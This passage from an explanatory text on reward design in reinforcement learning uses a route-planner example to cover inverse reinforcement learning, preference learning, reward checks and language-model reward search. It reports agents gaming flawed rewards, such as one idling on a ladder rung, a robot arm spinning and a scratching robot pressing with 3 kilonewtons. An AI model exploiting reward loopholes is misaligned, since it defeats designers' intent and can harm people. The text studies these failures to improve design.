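- The agent can't return often to the states that pay a high reward.
- It can often visit other states that are valuable as steps towards them but pay well below average in themselves.

Many trips include both one-time and open-ended actions. A delivery van, for example, can hand over a parcel only once but can wait outside the customer's house indefinitely. If it earns a point for each minute near the door and loses only 0.5 for each minute that passes, it will keep the parcel and wait.

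The same 5 points would be safe if used as a potential. The agent would earn 5 on entering the instrumental goal, earn nothing for staying and lose 5 on leaving, so the shaping reward would average zero in the long run under any policy.

The problem also occurs without a hand-written bonus. The paper describes an agent that played the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a reward function learned from people's judgements. To finish the level, the agent has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned function rewarded the agent for reaching the top of the ladder, because a good player would go there, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

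## Learning the weights from drivers and from stated preferences

A designer who can't say what a minute is worth can try to infer it from other people. In inverse reinforcement learning, the designer looks for a reward function that would explain the routes people drive. In preference learning, the designer asks people which of two trips they would rather take. With either method, the designer usually assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as minutes and congested stretches, and fits only the weights.

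### What one trip reveals

Suppose a driver takes the Ring and counts a congested stretch as a loss of 10 points and distance as no loss. The thresholds calculated earlier for a designer's charge then apply to the value the driver places on a minute. Choosing the Ring over the Detour implies a value of at least 0.213 points, and choosing it over the Direct route implies a value of at most 1.25 points.

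If the driver may also care about distance, we can infer much less from the trip. With charges of c per minute and k per kilometre, preferring the Ring to the Detour shows only that 47c + 35k is at least 10. A driver who didn't care about time but counted each kilometre as a loss of 0.3 points would make the same choice.

Real drivers are also inconsistent. No value of c fits someone who usually takes the Ring but has taken the Direct route once and the Detour once, because the Direct route requires c to be at least 1.25 and the Detour requires it to be at most 0.213. A method that learns from real trips has to allow for choices that aren't the best.

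### The maximum-entropy model

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that drivers take better routes more often, with probability

P(route) = e^R(route) / Z

where R(route) is the route's total reward and Z is the sum of e^R over all possible routes. Many distributions over routes would reproduce the drivers' average minutes, miles and turns. This one has the greatest entropy, which means that it adds no preference beyond those averages.

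The overall size of the weights measures how reliably drivers choose the best route, and the ratios between them are the exchange rates. In the model with the network's true weights, 95% of drivers take the Ring and nearly all the rest take the Direct route. If every weight is a tenth as large, the ratios don't change, so a congested stretch is still worth 20 minutes, but 53% of drivers take the Ring, 40% the Direct route and 7% the Detour.

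Training compares each feature's average over the drivers' trips with the average the model predicts. If the drivers average 28 minutes and the model predicts 35, training raises the penalty per minute. It stops when all the averages match.

Some earlier methods assigned probabilities to the choice at each junction instead. Suppose three equally good routes lead to the destination, and two of them share their first road. A junction-by-junction model gives the separate route half of the trips and the other two a quarter each, whereas the maximum-entropy model gives all three routes a third each. Like a discount per decision, the junction-by-junction model favours routes with few junctions.

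Ziebart and colleagues tested their model on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over twelve weeks. They split the records into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too noisy or too full of loops. They trained on a fifth of the remainder and tested on the other 7,403 trips. The model's 22 features counted the miles on each type of road and the turns of each kind.

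| Method | Average share of distance that matched the driver's route | Trips with at least a 90% match |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route, from road speeds | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Costs learned junction by junction | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The older junction-by-junction method achieved more than three-quarters of the improvement over the fastest route, so most of the improvement came from learning any weights at all. The features did not include the time of day or the weather, which Ziebart and colleagues left to later work, so the model could not represent a driver who avoids a road only at rush hour.

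### Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to a worldwide network of about 200 million road segments. The training set had 110 million trips and the validation set had 10 million, all recorded over two weeks from people using the app's navigation. The features included predicted travel time, distance, road surface, speed limit and road type.

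Calculating probabilities for every possible route in a network of this size takes a lot of computation. The researchers' method, receding horizon inverse planning, calculates them only for the first few steps away from the route the driver took. Beyond that, it assumes that the driver follows the single best path, which a standard search algorithm finds quickly. With a horizon of ten steps, the method produced the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than the full maximum-entropy method. The researchers also divided the world into regions and learned a separate reward for each.

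The final reward combined a neural network with a separate adjustment for every road segment and had 360 million parameters in all. A suggested route counted as correct only if it matched the driver's route exactly.

| Reward | Driving, worldwide | Driving, nine test cities | Two-wheelers, nine test cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time only | 38.9% | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Travel time and hand-set penalties | 42.8% | 42.7% | 44.8% |
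| Learned | 49.6% | 50.3% | 55.6% |

Barnes (2023), in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, reports these gains as 15.9% for driving and 24.1% for two-wheelers such as scooters. Both figures are relative improvements over the hand-set penalties, so the worldwide gain for driving is just under 7 percentage points. He calls both gains global, but the paper includes no worldwide data for two-wheelers.

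The form of the reward mattered more than the learning algorithm. The new method matched 45.5% of driving trips in the test cities with a simple weighted sum as the reward, and 50.3% with the richer reward. The maximum-entropy method matched 50.1% with the same richer reward.

An exact match is also an imperfect sign that the reward captures what drivers want. The trips came from people using navigation, and many of them were presumably following the app's suggestion, so their routes partly reflect the old reward.

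In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because it has a gate, and the app sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. The gate is almost never closed and drivers used the road anyway, so training gave that segment a large positive reward adjustment, which improved the route by making up for the map's mistake. If someone began closing the gate, the adjustment would still favour the road until training on new trips changed it.

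### Asking people to compare trips

Observed routes say nothing about trips that nobody takes, but a designer can describe such trips and ask people to compare them. The usual model of their answers is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

If trips A and B have equal rewards, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. The probability of preferring A rises as A's reward increases relative to B's. The formula is the maximum-entropy model with only two routes to choose from.

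Suppose a designer thinks a passenger's charge per minute is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, and asks whether they prefer the Ring or the Detour. With distance free and a congestion charge of 10, the Ring trails by 5.3 points at the lower charge and leads by 13.5 at the higher one. To represent a fairly inconsistent passenger, the designer divides these differences by ten. The passenger then chooses the Ring with a probability of 37% if the charge is 0.1 and 79% if it is 0.5. If they choose the Ring, the probability that the charge is 0.5 rises from 50% to

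0.79 / (0.79 + 0.37) = 68%

Without the division by ten, the same answer would raise it to 99.5%. So how much a designer learns from an answer depends heavily on how consistent the designer assumes people are.

When there are many answers, a program searches for the weights that make the whole set most probable. Designers can also use comparisons to repair a reward that failed in testing.

### Imagined trips and features from a language model

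Preference learning often requires comparing real or simulated trips, which can be expensive or dangerous to produce. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) avoids the need for these trips with a two-stage method called EARS.

In the first stage, one language model plays a stakeholder and another a facilitator. They list what people might want from the task, keep the items they can measure with the available data, and write each as a short program. They also estimate the range of each feature over an episode.

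In the second stage, EARS makes up trips by picking random values within those ranges. An imagined car trip might be "40 minutes, two congested stretches, 30 kilometres", not tied to a real route. EARS presents two such trips for someone to choose between, selecting the pair whose ranking varies most across the weights that still seem plausible. The two trips differ in at most two features, to make the choice easier. After each answer, EARS updates its estimates and selects another pair.

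The researchers tested EARS on the traffic, epidemic and insulin tasks from Pan and colleagues, with two true rewards for each task. They compared it with asking a language model to write the reward function directly. In one set of tests, both methods received the kind of description of the goals that a careful person might write, and a language model used it to answer EARS's questions. In another set, EARS received 2,000 answers simulated from the true reward. The scores below measure how closely the learned reward's ranking of 500 test episodes matches the true reward's, with 1 for an identical ranking.

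| Task and true reward | Written directly from the description | EARS, answers from a language model | EARS, simulated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic, no political cost | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Insulin, health first | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Insulin, cost of treatment | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Traffic, average speed | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

EARS helped most where direct writing did badly. But for the traffic reward that also counts safe distances, EARS did worse than direct writing when given the ordinary description. With a much more detailed description, EARS scored only 0.20, against 0.17 for direct writing. More detail didn't reliably help direct writing either. For insulin with health first, direct writing scored 0.16 with no description, 0.27 with the ordinary one and 0.21 with the detailed one.

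The choice of features mattered. When the researchers replaced the proposed features with the simulator's raw measurements, the score for the insulin reward based on cost fell from 0.71 to 0.07.

The simulated answers may make the method look better than it is. To simulate answers about imagined trips, the researchers had to translate the true reward into EARS's features. They fitted this translation to the same episodes they used for scoring. No people answered questions in any of the tests, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that people may struggle to compare trips that could never happen, such as 60 kilometres through a city centre in five minutes.

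### The written reward as evidence

A reward function that someone has already written is also evidence of what they want. In inverse reward design, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat it as reliable only in the situations the designer had in mind. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour there:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ e^(β × true return)

The true return here is what the agent would earn on average, measured by the true reward, if it followed the written reward in the designer's original environment. β represents how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

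One of their approximations clearly shows the link to inverse reinforcement learning. The program computes how an agent would behave under the written reward in the original environment, then runs maximum-entropy learning as if it had β demonstrations of that behavior.

In the earlier lava example, the written reward contains no information about lava because the designer never considered it. The robot therefore considers many possible weights and takes the path whose worst-case result is best. Some of those weights penalize lava heavily, so the robot goes around it.

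The same reasoning can keep a car off the Detour. Suppose a designer wrote the traffic-only reward while looking at a map of the centre and the orbital road. On that map, the planner takes the Ring, which is the right choice at any true charge up to 1.25 per minute, so charges of 0, 0.5 and 1 all remain plausible when the countryside is added.

| Route | No charge for time | 0.5 per minute | 1 per minute | Worst case |
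|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 80 | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| Ring | 90 | 76 | 62 | 62 |
| Detour | 100 | 62.5 | 25 | 25 |

A planner that takes the written reward literally uses the first column and picks the Detour. The cautious planner picks the Ring.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on small maps of grass and dirt, and added lava to 5% of the test squares. In the harder versions, the robot had only 50 numerical readings for each square and no lava detector. It still entered lava less often than a robot that followed the written reward literally. All methods did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as grass, dirt or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

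Caution also makes the robot avoid good surprises. A cautious route planner might refuse a new tunnel that saves ten minutes, because its designer had never considered tunnels. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, whose own example is a giant pot of gold, suggest that the robot ask the designer in such cases. Their method also depends on the list of possible rewards including one close to the true reward. The planner in the table could consider a charge for time only because minutes were among its features.

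### When drivers avoid turns that the model does not record

A feature missing from the model cannot receive a weight. If the missing feature affects people's choices, training attributes its influence to other features that vary with it.

Suppose drivers lose 10 points for each congested stretch, 0.5 for each minute and 1 for each turn, and don't mind distance. The Direct route has eight turns, the Ring three and the Detour two. The model includes only congestion and minutes. With enough trips from drivers who choose routes as the maximum-entropy model assumes, training gives penalties of 15.8 per congested stretch and 0.60 per minute. The congestion penalty absorbs most of the effect of turns, because the centre has more of both.

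| Route | Congested stretches | Minutes | Turns | Drivers' own reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2 | 20 | 8 | 62 | 56.3 |
| Ring | 1 | 28 | 3 | 73 | 67.3 |
| Detour | 0 | 75 | 2 | 60.5 | 54.8 |
| Back streets (new) | 0 | 50 | 20 | 55 | 69.9 |

The learned reward is 5.7 points lower than the drivers' own on each of the three original routes, so it predicts their choices perfectly, and no test on those routes could reveal the error. But when a route through the back streets opens, the planner sends drivers through twenty turns to avoid one jam, and they lose 18 points compared with the Ring. A designer who forgot turns but set the correct charges for congestion and time would have kept drivers on the Ring, because it would score 76 and the back-street route 75.

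Trained agents can act on such false credit. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes a simulated robot arm that was supposed to reach a target. In the training data, fast movement was slightly correlated with high reward, and the learned reward gave credit for speed. The arm folded up and spun. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) gives the example of a learned driving reward that depends on the brake light coming on instead of on the driver's reason for braking.

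Omitted circumstances can have the same effect as omitted features. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, list six reasons why a traveller might appear to avoid a tolled road:

- The toll is too expensive.
- The traveller has to reach a school by a deadline.
- No vehicle is available.
- The traveller lacks information about the road.
- The GPS record has a gap.
- Other travellers have congested the road.

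A flexible enough reward can fit all six, although only the first is a dislike of paying. If the reward represented a school deadline as a dislike of tolls, the planner would recommend bad routes during the school holidays.

Driving data also omit the preferences of people who aren't driving. Commuters who cut through Leonia's side streets reveal how much they value their own time, but not how much the noise bothers residents. A planner that learned its weights from those commuters would send more cars down the same streets, even if it had learned their preferences accurately.

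### Several explanations for the same trips

Many rewards fit the same behaviour, even when every feature is recorded. Ziebart and colleagues point out that a reward of zero everywhere makes every route optimal.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two rewards rank all policies in an environment identically exactly when you can turn one into the other using only potential-based shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and moving reward between an action's possible results without changing the action's average reward. A designer who only wants good behaviour in that environment doesn't need to know which of these rewards is the true one.

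The ambiguity matters when the environment changes. If distance carries no penalty, a driver who values a minute at 0.3 points and one who values it at 1 both take the Ring. If the 45-minute motorway without congestion opens, the first should switch to it and the second should not, because the two routes tie when a minute is worth 0.59 points. The planner could not tell from their earlier trips which driver was which.

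Learning can recover the weights when the features vary enough between roads and the model of the driver is correct. econirl's *Route choice on a synthetic road network* simulated 200 travellers on a network with 25 junctions. The true weights were 1 for road length, 0.5 for the attractiveness of the next junction and 1 for closeness to the goal. A standard statistical method estimated them at 1.18, 0.51 and 1.00, averaged over two runs. However, the method used the right features, and the simulated travellers followed exactly the choice model it was based on.

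### A wrong model of the driver

According to Skalse and Abate, most inverse reinforcement learning uses one of three models of behaviour. The first assumes that people always act optimally, the second that they choose better actions more often, and the third that they balance reward against keeping their behaviour random. All three are much simpler than real human behaviour, so the rewards inferred with them can be systematically wrong.

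Suppose a driver values a minute at 0.5 points but has never heard of the Ring, so they take the Direct route every day. A program that assumes the driver knows all three routes infers that a minute is worth at least 1.25 points to them. It will keep recommending the Direct route, and the driver will never find out about the better one. More trips of the same kind would only increase the program's confidence in its wrong estimate.

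### Better features, more varied data and further questions

One remedy is to give the model more features. The separate adjustments for each road in Google Maps can capture an unrecorded dislike of a particular junction. But they can't be transferred to a new road, and they absorb map errors along with people's preferences. Tran and colleagues recommend recording closed roads and legal prohibitions as facts about the network instead of including them in the reward. In Nottingham, that would mean correcting the entry for the gate.

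People can also teach a robot a feature it lacks. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) found that this improved the learned reward when one feature was missing, even with noisy examples from non-experts. It also warns that a badly learned feature can make the reward worse.

Other recent methods let the reward vary with context, such as the time of day. *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026) notes that most learning-based route models still don't try to interpret what they learn as the costs drivers perceive. A designer who plans to use the learned weights in a reward function needs that interpretation to be right, though a company that only wants to predict routes doesn't.

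Observing the same people in a second setting can separate explanations that fit equally well in the first. If the motorway opens and a driver stays on the Ring, a minute is worth at least 0.59 points to them, which rules out much of the original range from 0.213 to 1.25. Roadworks, new tolls and closures provide similar tests. Tran and colleagues found that few transport studies had tested their models against such changes. Most checked only whether a model could predict further trips on the same network, a test that the model without turns would pass.

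When the data fit several rewards, the planner can keep all of them and ask about the differences that matter. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) proposes that a robot first identify which features a person's teaching has left unclear, then ask for comparisons that clarify them. Before the motorway opened, a planner could ask a driver on the Ring to choose between 28 minutes with one jam and 45 minutes with none. It could ask about turns only if turns were already on its list of features.

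## Testing a reward function and revising it

A reward function gives each trip a score, whether a designer sets its weights by hand or learns them from drivers. Before an agent is trained, anyone can test the function by making up trips and checking their scores. Some faults show up only in a trained agent's behaviour, and a careless correction can cause new ones.

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks. Failing any of the first four in the table shows that the reward is flawed, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

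| Check | When to run it | A failure is |
|---|---|---|
| Does a term reward a method, without a safe form of shaping? | Before training | A flaw |
| Do the scores rank pairs of trips as people would? | Before training | A flaw |
| Do the scores favour risks that people would refuse? | Before training | A flaw |
| Does odd behaviour raise the return? | After training | A flaw |
| Is an outcome missing? | Before training | A warning |
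| Do two terms count the same outcome? | Before training | A warning |
| Is part of the task's specification undocumented? | Before training | A warning |
| Did the designer tune the reward to help the agent learn? | At each revision | A warning |

### Pairs of trips with an obvious winner

People find it hard to score trips consistently, but they can often easily say which of two is better. The Ring and the Detour make a good test pair, since few people would spend another 47 minutes in a car to avoid one jam. Comparing the Ring with the Direct route is a poor test because their true returns are only 3 points apart and passengers could reasonably disagree about which is better. The table scores the Ring and Detour pair and three others, first with the reward that penalises only traffic and then with an added time penalty of 0.5 per minute.

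| Better trip | Worse trip | Traffic only | Traffic and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | Detour | 90 against 100 | 76 against 62.5 |
| Ring | Ring plus nine laps of a quiet block | 90 against 90 | 76 against 22 |
| Direct route at 8:30 | Parking until 11:00, then the Direct route | 80 against 100 | 70 against 15 |
| Direct route | Staying at home | 80 against 0 | 70 against 0 |

The traffic-only reward fails on three of the four pairs. The tie counts as a failure because it gives the agent no reason to avoid the laps. Adding the time penalty corrects all three. Passing the test still proves little on its own, because the list contains only trips that somebody thought of.

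For self-driving cars, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* shows how a reward function can wrongly rank the crash above staying parked. In his example, a car earns 1 point for each of four stretches of road and loses 1 for crashing on the fifth, so it scores 3, while the parked car scores 0.

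Published rewards often had the same fault. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them closely. Nine of the ten gave enough information to score both trips, and seven of those nine rewards gave a higher return for the crash than for staying parked. Thirteen of the 19 papers used shaping, including eight of the ten studied closely. None of those eight explicitly separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping could change the best policy.

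### How much risk a reward allows

A reward can rank every pair of certain trips correctly and still favour reckless gambles. To test for this, the designer compares a safe trip B with a gamble that ends in either a good trip C or a bad trip A. The indifference point is the probability p of the good trip at which the gamble and the safe trip have the same average return:

G(B) = p × G(C) + (1 − p) × G(A)

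so p = (G(B) − G(A)) / (G(C) − G(A)).

Suppose roadworks in the centre may have finished. If they have, the Direct route takes 20 minutes without a jam and has a true return of 88. If they haven't, it takes 90 minutes with two jams and has a true return of 33. The Ring has a true return of 71 in either case. A planner with the true reward would therefore take the Direct route only if the probability that the centre was clear exceeded (71 − 33) / (88 − 33), or about 69%. The traffic-only reward gives the Direct route 100 if the centre is clear and 80 if it isn't, and gives the Ring 90, so a planner with that reward would take the Direct route at any probability above 50%.

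The designer can then ask passengers how sure they would want to be of arriving on time. Someone with a train to catch might say 95%, which would suggest that the reward needs a separate penalty for missing a deadline.

For driving, the safe choice is to stay parked, the good result is to arrive and the bad result is to crash halfway. Knox and colleagues convert the indifference point into a distance:

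kilometres per crash = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of the trip

Here p / (1 − p) is the number of completed trips for each crash, and the 0.5 accounts for the half trip before the crash. If a crash halfway round the Ring scores −1,000 in total and staying parked scores 0, driving and staying parked score the same when p / (1 − p) is 1,000 / 71, or about 14. Driving would score higher if the car went more than about 365 kilometres between crashes. A designer who wants at least 100,000 kilometres between crashes would have to set the crash score to about −284,000.

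The two published rewards that had correctly ranked the first pair failed this test. One of them, for crossing intersections, gives 1 point for success and deducts 10 for a collision and 0.01 for every step. Without the small step penalty, a car that crashed in one of every eleven attempts would score as well as one that never moved.

Knox and colleagues compared the rewards with estimates of how often American drivers crash. Under even the strictest of the nine rewards, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old and still score higher than a parked car. The comparison is rough, because the rate at which people crash isn't the rate at which they would choose not to drive. But society forbids drunk driving and lets sober teenagers drive, so the crash rate it accepts presumably lies between the rates of those two groups. Real-world safety standards also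 don't fit one of the nine papers, which presented its task as a racing video game.

Knox and colleagues accept that a very large crash penalty can teach an unskilled agent never to move, but they argue that the true reward shouldn't depend on how well the agent currently drives. They suggest starting with a better policy, or starting with a small crash penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. By the end of training, the agent would then be learning from the true reward.

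### One score for a whole ranking

Pair tests produce a list of failures, but a designer choosing between two rewards may want a single score. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the trajectory alignment coefficient, which measures how closely a reward's ranking of trips matches a person's:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

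Suppose a passenger ranks the Ring first, the Direct route second and the Detour last. The traffic-only reward ranks the Detour first, the Ring second and the Direct route last. The two rankings agree on one pair of routes and disagree on two, so σ = (1 − 2) / 3 = −0.33. Adding the time penalty raises σ to 1. If only arrival earns reward, all three pairs tie and σ is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

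The ranking can also include gambles. In an example that Muslimani and colleagues use, a safe drive scores 10, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores −50. A policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time averages 4, so it ranks above staying parked. Most people would rank staying parked higher. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is 0.67.

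A reward that favours a one-in-ten chance of crashing can score this high because the coefficient counts every pair of trips equally, however serious the mistake. A reward that put eleven of twelve trips in the right order but ranked the worst trip first would also score 0.67, and an agent trained on it would aim for the worst trip. A designer should therefore check which pairs are wrong, especially those that include the top-ranked trip.

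Potential-based shaping doesn't change the coefficient if the trips being compared start from the same point or the same distribution of points. The choice of trips affects the coefficient, and Muslimani and colleagues recommend using trips that differ in kind, such as those of half-trained agents with different rewards. In the small grid world they used, scores from 12 trips correlated highly with scores from 1,200. They also asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions. The practitioners chose the one that trained the better agent 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it.

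Setting weights from scratch is harder. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the weights of eight reward terms for a simulated spacecraft that has to land between two flags. One of the researchers had chosen the better landing in each of 148 pairs. All participants could see the returns their weights gave to the landings, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained with those six people's final weights landed between the flags 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but its size is very uncertain with so few people. Even with the coefficient, participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average.

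They therefore developed a way for a program to do the adjusting. The coefficient itself changes only when a pair of trips swaps places, which gives a program no hint about small changes in the weights. Their smooth version averages

y × tanh(α × (G₁ − G₂))

over all pairs, where y is 1 if the person preferred the first trip and −1 otherwise, and α sets how sharply the score responds to the difference in returns. Trained on the 148 pairs, it produced agents that landed on the pad 70% of the time. The standard method for learning from comparisons reached 50%, though the difference could be due to chance. The reward function that comes with the simulator reached 100%, so neither method matched a good hand-written reward.

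In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, the smooth coefficient gave progress along the track a weight of 7, compared with 0.5 under the standard method and 1 in the default reward. Its cars averaged 271 seconds per lap, compared with 278 for the standard method and 276 for the default reward. Muslimani and colleagues attribute the difference to pairs that the learned reward ranked wrongly. Under the standard method, these pairs counteracted the others so strongly that the weight stopped growing. The smooth coefficient uses tanh, which flattens out and limits their influence. This limit could be a drawback if a wrongly ranked pair involves a rare but serious event, such as a crash.

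### Choosing roads for the test

Because a faulty reward can look correct on one map and fail on another, a designer also has to choose where to test it. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a program that proposes the next test environment. In experiments with a simulated designer, the program's choices led to better rewards than environments chosen at random or by difficulty. Some of the most useful tests looked easy, such as one in which a self-driving car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles.

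In the route-planning example, the 90-kilometre motorway is the only road that exposes the flaw in a reward with correct penalties for traffic and time but none for fuel or wear. It also looks like an easy case, because it never has a jam.

### Measuring what the reward leaves out

An agent's return adds up only the terms in the reward, so it can't show that a term is missing. The planner that takes the Detour has a proxy return of 100, the highest possible. A designer who also recorded travel time would see that the trip took 75 minutes. It is therefore worth logging every outcome on the designer's original list, including those that seemed too small to need a penalty.

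A designer who uses a shaping reward should log the return with and without it. Knox recommends plotting both during training. If the return with shaping keeps rising while the return without it falls, the agent is probably pursuing the shaping reward at the expense of the task.

For navigation, a common measure is the shortest-path score described earlier, whose full name is success weighted by path length, or SPL:

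SPL = (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

N is the number of trips, and Sᵢ is 1 if trip i reached its destination and 0 otherwise. The shortest route has length ℓᵢ, and the route taken has length pᵢ. A trip scores 1 if it arrives by the shortest route, less if it arrives by a longer one, and 0 if it does not arrive.

Success weighted by path length (SPL) can reveal wasted distance that the success rate misses. When only arrival earns reward, a car that takes the Ring and adds nine laps of the quiet block still arrives every time, so its success rate is 100%. But it drives 115 kilometres where 10 would do, so its SPL is about 0.09.

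SPL (success weighted by path length) combines failed trips and inefficient routes in one number. An agent that always arrives but takes routes twice as long as necessary scores 0.5, and so does one that takes the shortest route on half of its trips and fails to arrive on the rest. Designers should therefore report the success rate alongside SPL.

SPL also ignores time. A car that parks until 11:00 and then takes the Direct route gets a perfect score of 1, compared with 0.4 for the Ring. Dividing the shortest possible time by the time taken would give the Ring 0.71, the Detour 0.27 and the parked car 0.12, but the Direct route would still score higher than the Ring because this version doesn't count traffic jams. Both versions are useful for finding wandering agents, but training a planner to maximise either would be another case of reward misspecification.

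### The same trip without the odd behaviour

When an agent does something strange, the designer needs to know whether the reward encourages it. Knox and colleagues suggest calculating the return of the suspect trip, then the return of the same trip changed only enough to remove the strange behaviour. If the original trip scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole.

Under the traffic-only reward, the car that parks until the jams clear scores 100, while the same trip without the wait scores 80, so the reward encourages waiting. A time penalty of 0.5 per minute lowers the scores to 15 with the wait and 70 without it. If a car still parked for two and a half hours under the revised reward, the designer should look for another cause, such as poor learning or a faulty map.

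Some loopholes limit an agent without ruining its performance, which makes them harder to spot. In one of the driving papers in the audit, the researchers rewarded a car for staying in the centre of the track and noticed that this kept it from taking the best line. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the papers they reviewed. They suspect the designers had run into such loopholes during development and adjusted the rewards until none remained.

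### Trial and error

Most designers write a reward, train an agent, watch it, and change the reward if they don't like what they see. All eight researchers from the driving papers who described their process to Knox and colleagues had used some version of this method. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

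The designer risks fitting the reward to one learning algorithm and its settings, which Booth and colleagues call overfitting. They studied it in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should be hungry for as few of its 200 steps as possible, but it can't eat while thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

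They trained agents with 5,196 such functions and ranked the functions by how long the agents stayed fed. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking (a correlation of 0.07). With one function, agents averaged roughly 13,000 fed steps over a whole training run at 0.99 and 94,000 at 0.8. Some change is unsurprising, because the discount factor partly defines the task. But changing only the learning rate, which sets how far each experience shifts the agent's estimates, altered the ranking almost as much (a correlation of 0.11). With a smaller set of 107 functions, most pairs of learning algorithms also produced unrelated rankings.

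They then gave 30 practitioners an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and ended with one that worked in easy layouts, 15 had overfitted, meaning that they had tried and rejected a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant rejected a reward that scored 138,092 with one of these algorithms and submitted one that scored 1,031. This test for overfitting is fairly severe, because it ignores which algorithm the participant had chosen, but it shows that a good result with one algorithm is weak evidence of a good result with another.

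Many of the final reward functions were wrong whichever algorithm learned from them. An optimal policy behaved correctly under 83% of them when food and water were in adjacent corners, but under only 47% when food and water were in opposite corners. Booth and colleagues trace most of the errors to participants who rated how good each state was and forgot that the agent adds the ratings up. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under these sensible-sounding ratings is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 at every step.

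A route designer could make the same mistake by giving a point for each quiet road because quiet roads are pleasant. The planner would then prefer routes with more quiet roads. The study covers only one small task, but 97% of the practitioners added shaping even though they could have solved the task without it.

### Language models that write and revise rewards

Language models can carry out the same loop of trial and error. The model reads a description of the task and writes several reward functions as code. A program trains an agent with each one, and the model then revises the best. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduces BIRD, a benchmark that compares such methods under matched conditions. It tests six published methods on simulated robots, from arms that press buttons to humanoids that walk. In most searches, the language model wrote eight rewards in each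 of five rounds, for a total of 40 trained agents. The rewards varied widely in quality. In one round of a button-pressing task, the best of the eight rewards produced an agent that succeeded 89% of the time, while the worst produced one that never succeeded.

REvolve, a method that keeps a population of reward functions instead of only the best one, did best on three of the four groups of tasks. RDA, whose only feedback comes from a vision model given images of the trained agent, beat it on the humanoid tasks. No other method was consistently ahead of the rest.

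The researchers also tested 30 design choices on nine tasks. Many were ideas from published methods, and only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the agent that had earned the most from its own reward during training
- giving the language model a summary of the results
- ranking rewards by whether their agents completed the task
- showing the language model the last four turns of its work

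Most revisions changed the weights in a sum without changing its structure. On ten robot-arm tasks, the researchers measured how far each round's best reward was from the reward that came with the task. Over five rounds, the distance fell significantly in only one of 40 method-task combinations and rose in ten. The searches therefore produced better agents without recovering the original reward. Some revisions may have made the reward easier to learn from, as the practitioners' changes did in the grid world.

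High scores did not guarantee the intended behaviour. Two of the paper's authors watched clips of trained agents and rated whether each completed its task and whether it did so naturally. Of 67 humanoid policies for walking and crawling, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To check whether the learning algorithm was at fault, the researchers wrote two simple policies by hand, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place. These earned about as much, so the benchmark's reward was at fault.

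In another task, a robot scratches a patient's itch. One trained policy scored well on the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, about the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. Force is hard to judge from a video, so a designer would need to log it.

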